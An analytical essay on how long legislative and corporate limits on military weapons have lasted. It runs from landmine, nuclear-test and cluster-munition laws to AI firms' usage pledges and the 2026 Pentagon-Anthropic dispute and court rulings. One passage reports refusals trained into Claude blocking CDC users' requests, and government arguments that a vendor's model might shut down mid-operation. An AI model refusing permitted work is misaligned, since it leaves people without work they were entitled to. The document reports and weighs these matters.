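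The law on use, passed in February 1996, forbade American forces to use antipersonnel mines for one year, starting three years after enactment. It exempted mines along international borders and in demilitarized zones, and Claymores, which a soldier sets off by hand. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Landmines*, the Pentagon opposed even this limited ban because its three main systems for scattering mines from aircraft and artillery mixed antipersonnel mines with antitank mines. The ban would have removed two-thirds of its scatterable antitank capability. In May 1998 Defense Secretary William Cohen and General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked the Senate for relief. They wrote that no technical substitute would be ready before 2003 and estimated that Korea alone would need 17,000 more troops.

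Congress backed down in the defense authorization act of October 1998, and the moratorium never took effect. The three-year delay had probably made the moratorium easier to pass, but it also gave the Pentagon time to defeat it.

Presidents have set the policy on use ever since. Clinton gave up long-lasting mines outside Korea in 1996, George W. Bush promised to stop using them everywhere after 2010, Obama ruled out all antipersonnel mines outside Korea, Trump's Pentagon reversed that in 2020, and Biden restored it in 2022 (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy*, 2024). On December 2, 2025, Hegseth rescinded the Biden policy in a Department of War memo and ordered a new one within 90 days. One aim was to end geographic limits, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*.

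American use of mines has changed much less than American policy on them. American forces scattered 117,634 mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991. Landmine Monitor's *United States Mine Ban Policy* records only one use between then and 2022, a single mine in Afghanistan in 2002. Government auditors found that commanders in the Gulf had been reluctant to use mines because they hampered their own troops' movement and could kill them (Landmine Monitor's *Backgrounder on US Landmine Transfers to Ukraine* (2024)).

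### Chemical and biological weapons

The two criminal laws on biological and chemical weapons are the most durable of the American limits listed here. President George H. W. Bush signed the biological weapons law in May 1990, the chemical weapons law followed in 1998, and Congress has repealed neither. The former CIA lawyer at In Re Arkansas attributes the American ban to a different law, the Chemical and Biological Weapons Control and Warfare Elimination Act of 1991, but that act mainly imposes sanctions on foreign governments that use such weapons.

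Both statutes banned weapons that the military no longer hoped to keep. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, the United States joined the treaty against them in 1975, and the criminal law followed in 1990. Chemical weapons come closer to being an exception. The Army began making new nerve gas shells as late as 1987, but the United States stopped production in 1990, signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993 and ratified it in 1997. The 1998 act exempted government personnel who held the old weapons until they could be destroyed, and the last were destroyed in July 2023.

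These laws have been applied more to private citizens than to military commanders. Federal prosecutors used the chemical weapons law against a woman who had spread irritant chemicals on the door and car of her husband's lover. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court held that the law did not cover such an ordinary crime.

### Belgium

Belgium was the first country to ban antipersonnel mines by statute, in 1995, and the first to ban cluster munitions, in 2006. A cluster munition is a bomb or shell that scatters many smaller ones, some of which fail to explode and lie in the ground much like mines. Belgium later joined the Mine Ban Treaty, signed in 1997, and the Convention on Cluster Munitions, signed in 2008.

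Belgium's armed forces destroyed their stocks of mines by 1997 and of cluster munitions by 2010. The laws banning both weapons were still in force in 2025, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had led several other European governments to reconsider their bans on mines. Belgium doesn't border Russia, and as a member of NATO it can count on allies that have kept more of their weapons, so the bans have been less of a military disadvantage for it than they would be for Finland.

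### The cases side by side

| Limit | Form | Years in force | How it ended, or where it stands | Did the military want the weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear tests | Permanent clause in a spending law, later in the code | Pause and cap from 1992; full ban 1996 to 1998 | Lifted by its own terms when India tested; the text remains, and no explosive tests followed through 2025 | Yes in 1992, less as laboratories found substitutes |
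| US low-yield warheads (Spratt-Furse) | Permanent law | 1993 to 2003 | Repealed at the Pentagon's request; a duty to ask Congress before development replaced it | Little in 1993; by 2003 it wanted freedom to do research |
| US anti-satellite tests | Yearly limits | Partial from 1984; full ban December 1985 to 1988 | Lapsed after the Pentagon dropped the missile | Yes, though development went badly |
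| US landmine exports | Temporary law, repeatedly extended | 1992 to 2014 | Expired; policy took over, and mines went to Ukraine in 2024 | Little at stake for US forces |
| US landmine use | One-year ban with a three-year delay | Never | Congress gave way four months before it was to start | Yes |
| US biological weapons | Permanent criminal law under a treaty | Since 1990 | In force | No, since 1969 |
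| US chemical weapons | Permanent criminal law under a treaty | Since 1998 | In force | No, by then |
| Belgian landmines | Act of parliament, treaty later | Since 1995 | In force | It gave up its stocks |
| Belgian cluster munitions | Act of parliament, treaty later | Since 2006 | In force | It gave up its stocks |

Nine laws from two countries are too few to give a survival rate, though they can contradict an explanation that claims to cover all of them. They are also the famous ones, so the sample leaves out bills that died in committee and obscure limits that everybody obeyed without comment. It also omits limits from Congress that would complicate the pattern, such as the yearly rider on cluster munition exports, which presidents have waived, and the 2003 vote to end funding for the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness surveillance program. A law's years in force don't show what the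 military would have done without it. Most of these limits concern objects that somebody has to build, test or ship, so the record may not apply well to software.

### What kept a limit alive

All four laws backed by a treaty in force survive, and none of the five without one still binds. This is the clearest pattern in the table, but the order of events weakens it as an explanation, since Belgium legislated first and negotiated later. Treaty membership also partly reflects what the military was willing to give up, because governments tend to join treaties against weapons they have already decided to do without. Clinton refused to sign the Mine Ban Treaty because of Korea and the mixed minefields, which were also the Pentagon's reasons for opposing the moratorium on use.

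Treaties do seem to have some effect of their own. In 1996 the Clinton White House defended the test limit, a restriction on the executive branch itself, because loosening it would have hurt a negotiation. Leaving a treaty can also be harder than repealing a law. Congress can repeal a statute during a war, but the Mine Ban Treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. Even so, five neighbors of Russia that were at peace (Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland) gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty.

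*Permanent wording.* The evidence in the table is mixed. Spratt-Furse was permanent and Congress repealed it, while the export moratorium was temporary and lasted more than twice as long. The form of a law determines who has to win the next vote. The opponents of Spratt-Furse needed a majority in both chambers to repeal it, which took them ten years. Supporters of the anti-satellite ban had to win every year, and the limit ended when they lost by eight votes in 1988. The export moratorium ended without a vote because nobody extended it in 2014. Permanence protects a limit best against inattention and narrow defeats, and much less against a president and a congressional majority who both want the weapon.

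The reciprocal clause in the test limit let a foreign government end an American prohibition without any action by Congress, as India did. Brown's 1985 amendment would have given the Soviet Union the same power. Such clauses make a ban easier to pass because they answer the charge of unilateral disarmament, but they also make how long it lasts depend on the least restrained country.

Verification probably matters more to whether a military obeys a limit than to whether a legislature keeps it. Seismic stations detect nuclear tests around the world, and radar can track the debris of a broken satellite. Yet the limits on nuclear and anti-satellite tests both ended, one by 1988 and the other by 1998. The biological weapons law has lasted longer than either, although a weapons laboratory can look much like a vaccine laboratory and the treaty behind the law has no inspectors.

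Weak military demand accounts for more of the table than the other three explanations. It is also the basis of the main objection to statutory limits, which is that legislatures mainly ban what armed forces do not want. On this view, a ban lasts because no one with influence opposes it, and its age is not evidence of its strength. Considerable evidence supports this view. The biological weapons law confirmed a decision that a president had made two decades before. The export moratorium stopped a trade worth less than $100,000 a year in commercial licenses. When the Pentagon did ask Congress to lift a limit, Congress acted quickly. It granted relief from the moratorium on mine use about five months after Cohen and Shelton's letter, and it repealed Spratt-Furse less than nine months after the budget request.

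The anti-satellite case shows that the objection does not hold as a general rule. The Air Force's weapon had just destroyed a satellite, the service planned to buy more than a hundred, and the president described himself as personally committed to the program. Congress stopped the tests anyway and kept the ban in place after he asked it not to. Coughlin's remark about development problems means that the ban was not the only reason the program ended, and a cheaper or more reliable missile might have outlasted it. But a program with technical problems needs tests more than one without them, so the ban did it more harm. Party control also helped the ban last, because Democrats held the House throughout, whereas in 2003 Republicans held both chambers and the presidency.

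Spratt-Furse mostly supports the objection. It lasted while the armed forces cared little about low-yield warheads, and Congress repealed it within a year of a formal request. The repeal kept only the rule that nobody could start building such a weapon without a vote of Congress approving it. In 2018 the Trump administration therefore had to ask Congress to authorize a low-yield warhead for submarine missiles. Congress did so, and the Navy had deployed the warhead by early 2020.

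## How long vendors' own limits have lasted

The Spratt-Furse ban on low-yield warheads lasted ten years before Congress repealed it, but a company can drop its own limit by editing a web page. The military can also buy from another company, so a vendor's limit may not restrict it even if the vendor keeps the limit for decades.

### Project Maven

In September 2017 Google signed an 18-month contract that let the Pentagon use its AI tools to analyze drone footage for Project Maven. The contract ran through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had used the arrangement to conceal its role. The contract became public in March 2018. Several employees resigned, and almost 4,000 signed a petition against the work, according to Silicon UK. On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March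 2019, people familiar with the meeting told Fortune (2018). Executives had played down the deal as worth $9 million, but Google expected it to grow to $250 million a year.

Google's withdrawal left the Pentagon nine months to find a replacement, and it had plenty of candidates. More than 100 companies had attended an industry event about Maven in October 2017, according to Fortune (2018), and IBM, Amazon and Microsoft had competed with Google for the work. Microsoft took up drone-footage work in 2019 for $30 million and Amazon in 2020 for $20 million, according to Data Center Dynamics. The two awards together were worth more than five times Google's contract. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who founded the watchdog Tech Inquiry, found them in federal contract records. By December 2019 Palantir was reportedly working on the program too, under the internal name "Tron" (The Next Web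 (2019) relayed the report). Palantir later built Claude into its Maven Smart System.

The protest changed who did the work and may have delayed some of it, but the Pentagon still applied AI to drone footage.

### The pledges that Google and OpenAI withdrew

Six days after Greene's announcement, Google published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose is to injure people and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. In the same document, Google said it would keep working with governments and armed forces in other areas.

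On February 4, 2025, Google removed its list of AI uses it had pledged to avoid. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead in it. In the new text, Google promised human oversight and respect for international law but did not rule out any specific use. The pledge had lasted six years and eight months, longer than Congress kept its full ban on anti-satellite tests. That December, the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, and the classified deal followed in April 2026.

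Google's employees forced the company to back down in 2018 but could not do so again. Fortune (2026) reported that after the 2026 deal, Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. By then, Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms.

OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 10, 2024. The new policy dropped those words but still banned using the service to develop weapons or harm people. The Intercept noticed the change two days later. OpenAI said it wanted to allow national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Just over two years after the change, the company signed its agreement for classified networks.

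Both companies rewrote their policies well before they signed the contracts that the old wording would have blocked or made awkward. This suggests that the old wording had some influence inside the companies, since they would not have needed to remove rules that everyone ignored. But neither company had to ask its customers, its users or any public body before making the change.

### Landmine parts

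Some vendor limits have held much longer. Human Rights Watch's *Exposing the Source* (1997) named 47 American companies that had helped make antipersonnel mines, their components or the systems that deliver them. Before publishing, the group asked each company in writing to renounce the business. Seventeen agreed, 17 declined, and 13 sent no written answer.

Motorola was the first supplier to limit its sales for use in mines, in 1996. A film shot in Cambodia had shown a Khmer Rouge guerrilla opening a Chinese mine with a Motorola chip inside, and a company audit then confirmed that Motorola parts were also in two American mine systems. Motorola promised to do "everything reasonably possible" to avoid knowingly selling parts intended for antipersonnel mines, and it sent its subsidiaries a 40-page guide to the policy. Several smaller firms copied the promise almost word for word. A plastics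 company in Minnesota arranged to return its molds to the mine maker that had used them.

Dyno Nobel, an explosives company, at first reserved the right to supply mine components again in "unforeseeable and demonstrably legitimate" circumstances. The Norwegian government owned most of its parent company and had banned mine production at home, so Norwegian reporters asked whether the government would let an American subsidiary get around the ban. Within days Dyno Nobel dropped the reservation.

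In April 2000 the group wrote again to 27 companies that had not signed up, and one of them, Quantic Industries, changed its mind. Human Rights Watch's *Production of Antipersonnel Mines* lists 23 that still had not signed up, among them General Electric, Lockheed Martin, Raytheon and Alliant Techsystems. Alliant had won $336 million in contracts for antipersonnel and antitank mines between 1985 and 1995.

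The companies that renounced mines seem to have kept their word, but nobody was asking them for mines. The last American contracts for antipersonnel mines ended in late 1996, and the Pentagon had no plans to buy more through 2004. If it had wanted more, it could have bought them from Alliant and the other companies that refused to renounce them.

The pledges may now face their first real test. American policy has allowed the production of antipersonnel mines again since December 2025, according to a page that FCNL (2020), a Quaker lobbying group, has since updated. Some of the companies that signed have changed hands. Raytheon took over Hughes Aircraft's defense business in 1997, and Vishay bought control of Siliconix in 1998. Hughes and Siliconix had renounced mines, but Raytheon and Vishay had refused to. It is unclear whether a pledge made in a letter to a human rights group binds a new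 owner.

### Textron and cluster munitions

Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, announced in August 2016 that it would stop by March 2017. Its bomb, the CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon, was the only cluster munition that the US government said met its export standard, a failure rate below 1 percent. Saudi Arabia had dropped the bomb in Yemen, where researchers found several with failed submunitions.

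Textron faced pressure from several sources. According to Human Rights Watch (2016), Bob Plain, a local reporter in Providence, began asking the company about Yemen, and his coverage drew in Quaker activists. Stop Explosive Investments' *Textron to end the production of cluster munitions* describes an investor campaign in which the peace group PAX counted 49 financial institutions with a total of about $12.4 billion in Textron. In May 2016 the Obama administration suspended transfers of cluster munitions to Saudi Arabia, and in June the House came within 12 votes of barring funds for them.

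Textron gave commercial reasons for ending cluster bomb production. Its regulatory filing cited reduced orders and the difficulty of winning export approvals in the "current political environment" (Abramson and Jensen, *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production*, 2016). The Pentagon had not budgeted for new cluster munitions since 2007, so the product depended on foreign sales. A company spokesman still defended the bomb as "smart" and "reliable" (ARY News, *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production*, 2016). The campaign against cluster bombs probably mattered mostly by making exports harder to approve. Defense Daily put Textron's restructuring charge at $110 million to $140 million, largely because of this decision.

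Orbital ATK, which made a key component of the bomb, then stopped too. Northrop Grumman later bought Orbital ATK and took over its contract to test the shelf life of the Pentagon's cluster munitions, but gave up that contract in 2021 (Human Rights Watch, *US Defense Contractor Distances Itself from Cluster Munitions*, 2021).

The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) traces the Israeli artillery shell that the Pentagon chose when it wanted cluster munitions again. IMI Systems, an Israeli state company, developed the shell, and the US military began testing it in 2017. Elbit Systems, a private company, bought IMI in 2018. After a backlash from investors in countries that had joined the treaty against cluster munitions, Elbit canceled the shell and promised to build no such weapons. But the Israeli government had set up a new state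 company, Tomer, which had no such restriction. In September 2025 the US Army signed a three-year, $210 million contract with Tomer for the shell, now called the XM1208. A 2024 Army publication lists Elbit as a production partner, which casts some doubt on its promise.

The contract allows orders of up to $829.1 million, according to the Center for International Policy's *Recommit to Restraint in U.S. Cluster Munitions Policy*. In December 2025 the Army began looking for American manufacturers that could make 30,000 of the shells a year. Mines Action Canada (2026) reports that Israel resumed production of cluster munitions to fill the American order.

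The XM1208 is fired from a howitzer, so it does not directly replace Textron's air-dropped bomb. Elbit and Tomer are a closer match. Investors could press Elbit because they could sell its shares, but Tomer is government-owned and has no private shareholders.

### What the firms that held had in common

Most importantly, these companies gave up little. Human Rights Watch found no American company that seemed to earn a significant part of its income from mines, and Textron's bomb had no American orders and a shrinking export market. The Pentagon was not trying to buy the weapons these firms refused to make. Weak military demand also explains much of the record of bans passed by Congress.

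These companies were also open to pressure from people outside the defense business. Motorola sold phones and pagers to the public, Textron and Elbit had investors who objected to the weapon, and Dyno Nobel's majority owner was a government with its own ban. Campaigners could show the public a particular chip in a particular mine, and they had the support of an international movement for a treaty.

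Even companies with a small stake in landmines sometimes refused to renounce the business. General Electric refused, although its landmine contracts from 1989 to 1992 came to only $667,000. Raytheon had been a minor supplier of transistors and had sold that operation, but it replied that it did not generally renounce lines of business. Companies seem to dislike giving up an option even when they have no plans to use it.

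The AI companies of 2026 face the same public exposure, but demand for their product isn't weak. The Pentagon wants it more each year and for general use, so a vendor that limits one application can lose the whole account. Google's retreat from Maven doesn't fit this pattern, because the company gave up a business that it expected to grow, though it later reversed that limit.

### The arithmetic of substitution

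One company's refusal rarely binds the buyer, because a limit holds only if every vendor able to do the job keeps it. Suppose each of *n* such vendors keeps a given limit with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The probability that all of them keep it is 0.8ⁿ. That is 0.41 for four vendors, the number of AI labs that won Pentagon awards in the summer of 2025, and 0.21 for seven, the number of companies the Pentagon signed by May 1, 2026.

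These figures are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often vendors keep such limits. But for any probability below 1, the chance that all *n* vendors keep the limit falls as *n* grows. For an even chance that all seven vendors refuse the buyer, each would have to keep the limit with a probability of about 0.91. The chance also falls over time. If each vendor's limit has a 0.8 chance of surviving each year, the chance that all four vendors keep it for three years is 0.07. A statute binds the buyer itself, so the number of vendors does not matter.

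The assumption of independence is the weakest part of the calculation. Engineers at rival labs follow the same news and may protest together. Suppose that in half of all cases employee pressure is strong at every vendor, and each keeps the limit with probability 0.95. In the other half, pressure is weak at every vendor and the probability is 0.65. The average is still 0.8, but the vendors now tend to keep or drop the limit together.

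| Capable vendors | Chance that all hold, acting independently | Chance that all hold, with shared employee pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.37 |

Shared pressure helps most when there are many vendors. If the vendors always moved together, the chance would be 0.80 no matter how many there were. A company whose staff want to limit military use therefore has good reason to hope its competitors' staff want the same.

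The buyer can also put pressure on several vendors at once. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* reports that, while the Pentagon was threatening Anthropic, one participant acknowledged that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for talks with the other labs. If such pressure lowers each vendor's probability of keeping its limits from 0.8 to 0.5, the probability that four independent vendors all keep theirs is only 0.06. The article also reports that the labs may have feared revolts like the one at Google in 2018, which would have pushed them to keep their limits.

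When some vendors' models are better than others, the military has fewer real alternatives. In February 2026 Claude was the only AI model available on the military's classified systems, so for a few months *n* was close to one. The count of seven companies in May overstates the choice, because Amazon Web Services and Nvidia are better known for cloud computing and chips than for leading models. The number also depends on the use. xAI was the only leading lab to bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software, while OpenAI took part only to turn voice commands into digital instructions. Still, the Pentagon needs only one willing bidder whose product works.

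Switching costs protect a vendor's limit for a time. In another example with invented numbers, a forbidden use is worth $50 million a year to the buyer, and the best unrestricted model is worth $30 million a year less for everything else. Switching costs $60 million once. The buyer gains $20 million a year by switching, so it needs three years to recover the cost. If the rival model catches up after one year, the buyer breaks even in less than two. A vendor with a better product can therefore hold its limit for a while if it keeps its lead, but a buyer that objects to vendors having any veto may switch at a loss.

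### Replacing Claude

The Pentagon quickly found other willing suppliers. xAI had reportedly accepted "all lawful use" at every level of classification before the break with Anthropic. OpenAI signed on the day of the break, and Google signed two months later. By May 1, nine weeks after the break, seven companies had agreements for classified networks, including SpaceX, which had merged with xAI. The Pentagon said the agreements would prevent "AI vendor lock," according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*.

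Removing Claude took much longer. In February a senior official conceded to Axios that replacing it would be massively disruptive. The department was still using Anthropic's models in late April, and in June it was still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In July the Air Force Research Laboratory told contractors to find and remove every Anthropic product by September 1 (TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026), citing Breaking Defense). On September 11 Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that the department expected to finish moving its classified workloads within weeks.

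The BBC reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products, just over seven months after the break. The original target was the end of August, according to 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, a Korean report that relays the BBC's. It puts the delay at about two months and attributes it to the large number of systems that contained Claude. Qué!'s *El Pentágono deja de usar Claude de Anthropic* (2026) puts the delay at more than a month, which fits the dates better.

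The seven months cover the Pentagon's own use. Part of the work fell to Palantir, the integrator, and the reports do not say how well the replacements perform in its system. The Pentagon also had unusual reasons to hurry, since its leaders had publicly called the supplier a security risk and a federal appeals court upheld that designation in September (Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026)). An agency that merely disliked a vendor's terms might have taken longer or not switched at all.

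Anthropic's two exceptions presumably still applied to the military's use of Claude until October. But they no longer limited what the military could do with AI on classified networks once another company's model was running there.

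## What a government can do to a vendor that refuses

A government that dislikes a vendor's terms can buy from another supplier, and by October 2026 the Pentagon had done so. Within a week of Anthropic's refusal, the president had also ordered every federal agency to drop the company, and Secretary Hegseth had labeled it a national security risk under two laws. One federal court has since ruled that the government was retaliating against a critic, but another has upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude.

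### From the award to the ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. American intelligence and defense agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon did not treat those terms as a security problem. One of its agencies gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and an award of up to $200 million followed in July 2025.

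The disagreement began that fall, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up all but two. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another vendor if it wanted one.

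The government later based much of its case on two incidents. Michael says Anthropic's leaders told him at a December 4 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a Pentagon software contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation. The record does not show whether the executive was worried about Claude's reliability, the law or something else. Before the department took any action, Amodei told it that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

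On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable." He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

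### What the government did

On February 27, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the phase-out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every contractor, supplier and partner of the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic," whether or not it concerned military work.

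Several agencies cut off Claude within hours, and the paperwork followed the next week. On March 2, Michael wrote a four-page memo giving the reasons for a designation, and on March 3 Hegseth signed the formal finding. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." By March 6 the department's chief information officer had ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days.

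Hegseth relied on two statutes. Section 3252 of title 10, which dates from the defense authorization act for 2011, lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its national security systems. Section 4713 of title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, gives agency heads a similar power over information technology. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can review an exclusion under section 4713. According to Lawfare, this is why Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, one in that court and one in California.

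| Measure | Legal basis | What it did | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act threat, February 24 | Act of 1950 | Nothing beyond the threat | Hegseth never invoked it |
| President's order, February 27 | No statute named | Told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products | Lin barred agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, February 27 | None, as the government later conceded | Barred military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Lin ruled it unlawful |
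| Designation, March 3 | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Excluded Anthropic from national security systems, even as a subcontractor | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| Exclusion, March 3 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Excluded Claude from the Pentagon's systems and its contractors' work on them | The D.C. Circuit upheld it; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference during a war, MeriTalk reported. For most of the year, the Pentagon could therefore continue removing Claude while the other agencies were free to use it.

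### The Pentagon's case about dependence

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the department "has no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans," which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). If he was right, Anthropic's exceptions didn't prevent the military from doing anything it wanted to do. The department objected to depending on a supplier that claimed any exceptions at all.

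That worry had some basis. Claude was then the only AI model on the military's classified systems, and commanders who plan around a tool need to know beforehand that they can use it. Even a narrow exception leaves some cases unclear, and an officer cannot wait for a vendor's lawyers to settle them. If Michael's account is accurate, the military would have had to phone the company for permission. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit, argues that a company cannot expect to become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations."

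Government lawyers also told Lin in July that the department could not evaluate large AI models as it would hardware because the models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" (ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026)). They argued that a supplier with strong moral views might build those views into the next version without telling its customer.

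The military got Claude partly through other companies' products. The government also argued that it was not enough for the Pentagon to stop buying from Anthropic, because ordinary purchasing powers would not remove the company as a subcontractor. Lin found no mention of this argument in Michael's memo, and she pointed to a rule that restricts subcontracts with suspended or debarred firms. But the rule she quotes exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, so it may not have covered every contractor's use of Claude.

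Anthropic's reply was mostly technical, and the government did not rebut it. Once a Claude model is installed on a Pentagon system, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users type. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone uses it, and the department decides when to install one. On March 17 Michael declared that Anthropic's leaders were reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude around a military operation, but a week later he had dropped the claim. By the summer the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model.

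These concessions removed the fear that Anthropic would switch Claude off in the middle of a battle, but an officer could still be unsure whether a particular use would breach the contract. On the classified systems, however, Anthropic's only ways to stop a use it considered forbidden were to object, sue or stop supplying new versions.

### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim. She applied the usual three-part test for First Amendment retaliation.

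1. The plaintiff engaged in protected speech. Lin held that Anthropic had, because limits on military AI are a matter of great public concern, even when a company discusses them during contract talks.
2. The government's response would deter an ordinary speaker. The government did not dispute this.
3. The speech was a substantial motive for the response. Lin relied on the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance," and Michael had written that the risk grew as the company behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

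The government then had to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin found that it had not proved this. The restrictions had been in place for two years without complaint, and officials first raised the idea that Anthropic was a supply chain risk after the dispute became public. The government's lawyers had also written that the department feared secret changes to Claude regardless of what the contract said. Lin inferred that Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by accepting the Pentagon's terms.

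That inference is open to question, because Hegseth had told Anthropic in a private meeting that he would act if it did not accept the contract term, and he acted when the deadline came. This suggests that the refusal was at least the trigger. Lin's reasoning is stronger on the size of the response. The refusal might explain why the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, but it does not explain the order for agencies with no military role to do the same, or the ban on contractors' unrelated business with the company.

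On due process, Lin held that the government had damaged Anthropic's reputation and taken away its right to compete for federal work without first telling the company why or letting it respond. She found that a hearing would have mattered because Michael's memo relied on a mistake about Anthropic's access to its models, and the company could easily have corrected that mistake.

For other vendors, the most important part of Lin's ruling is her reading of section 3252. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as aimed at covert acts, such as hiding malicious code. Anthropic, by contrast, had stated its conditions openly. She reasoned that a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or insisting on its terms, and that if it did, the limits Congress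 put on the Secretary's power would be meaningless.

Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped steps that the law requires. He had to determine that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available and explain to congressional committees which ones he had considered, but his notices to the committees did not include that explanation. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. Because Michael wrote his memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result, Lin concluded that the stated reasons were probably a pretext.

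Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin's order also does not stop the Pentagon from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic or require anyone to use Claude.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

Four weeks later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under section 4713 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

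1. Section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product, so as to "deny" or disrupt its use.
2. To manipulate means only to arrange, operate or control skillfully, and to deny means only to decline to allow. Neither word requires a bad motive or secrecy.
3. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, and on more than one occasion these have stopped it from doing what government users asked.
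4. A recent dispute over whether the contract barred a use of Claude in an overseas military operation left the department unsure that Claude would perform as needed.
5. The department therefore had "ample support" for finding a risk that the law covers, especially since courts defer to it on national security.

CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, gives the majority's definitions in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) and quotes its summary of the test, "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it." Henderson disputed the majority's reading in her dissent, arguing from the same text and its legislative history that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors" who use deception. She wrote that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce restrictions the department considers unreasonable poses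 "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

The wording partly supports each side. The phrase "or otherwise manipulate" ends a list that starts with sabotage, and judges often read a general word at the end of a list as covering only things like those before it, which favors Henderson. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that the others do not require malice. The phrase "any person" also favors the majority, since Congress could have written "adversary," as it had in section 3252.

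The majority's factual claims are easier to challenge than its grammatical argument. Restrictions a company trains into a model are common across the industry, so they cannot by themselves explain why the Pentagon excluded Anthropic and signed up its competitors. The refusals Lin describes involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. On the Pentagon's own systems, the two disputed exceptions were only contract terms. The dispute over the overseas operation is the only fact in the argument specific to Anthropic. Lin gave it little weight because Amodei had confirmed that the company did not object, but the majority was more concerned that the question had come up at all. A Reuters report in Defense News quotes Katsas on the prospect of "overly constrained AI models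 shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

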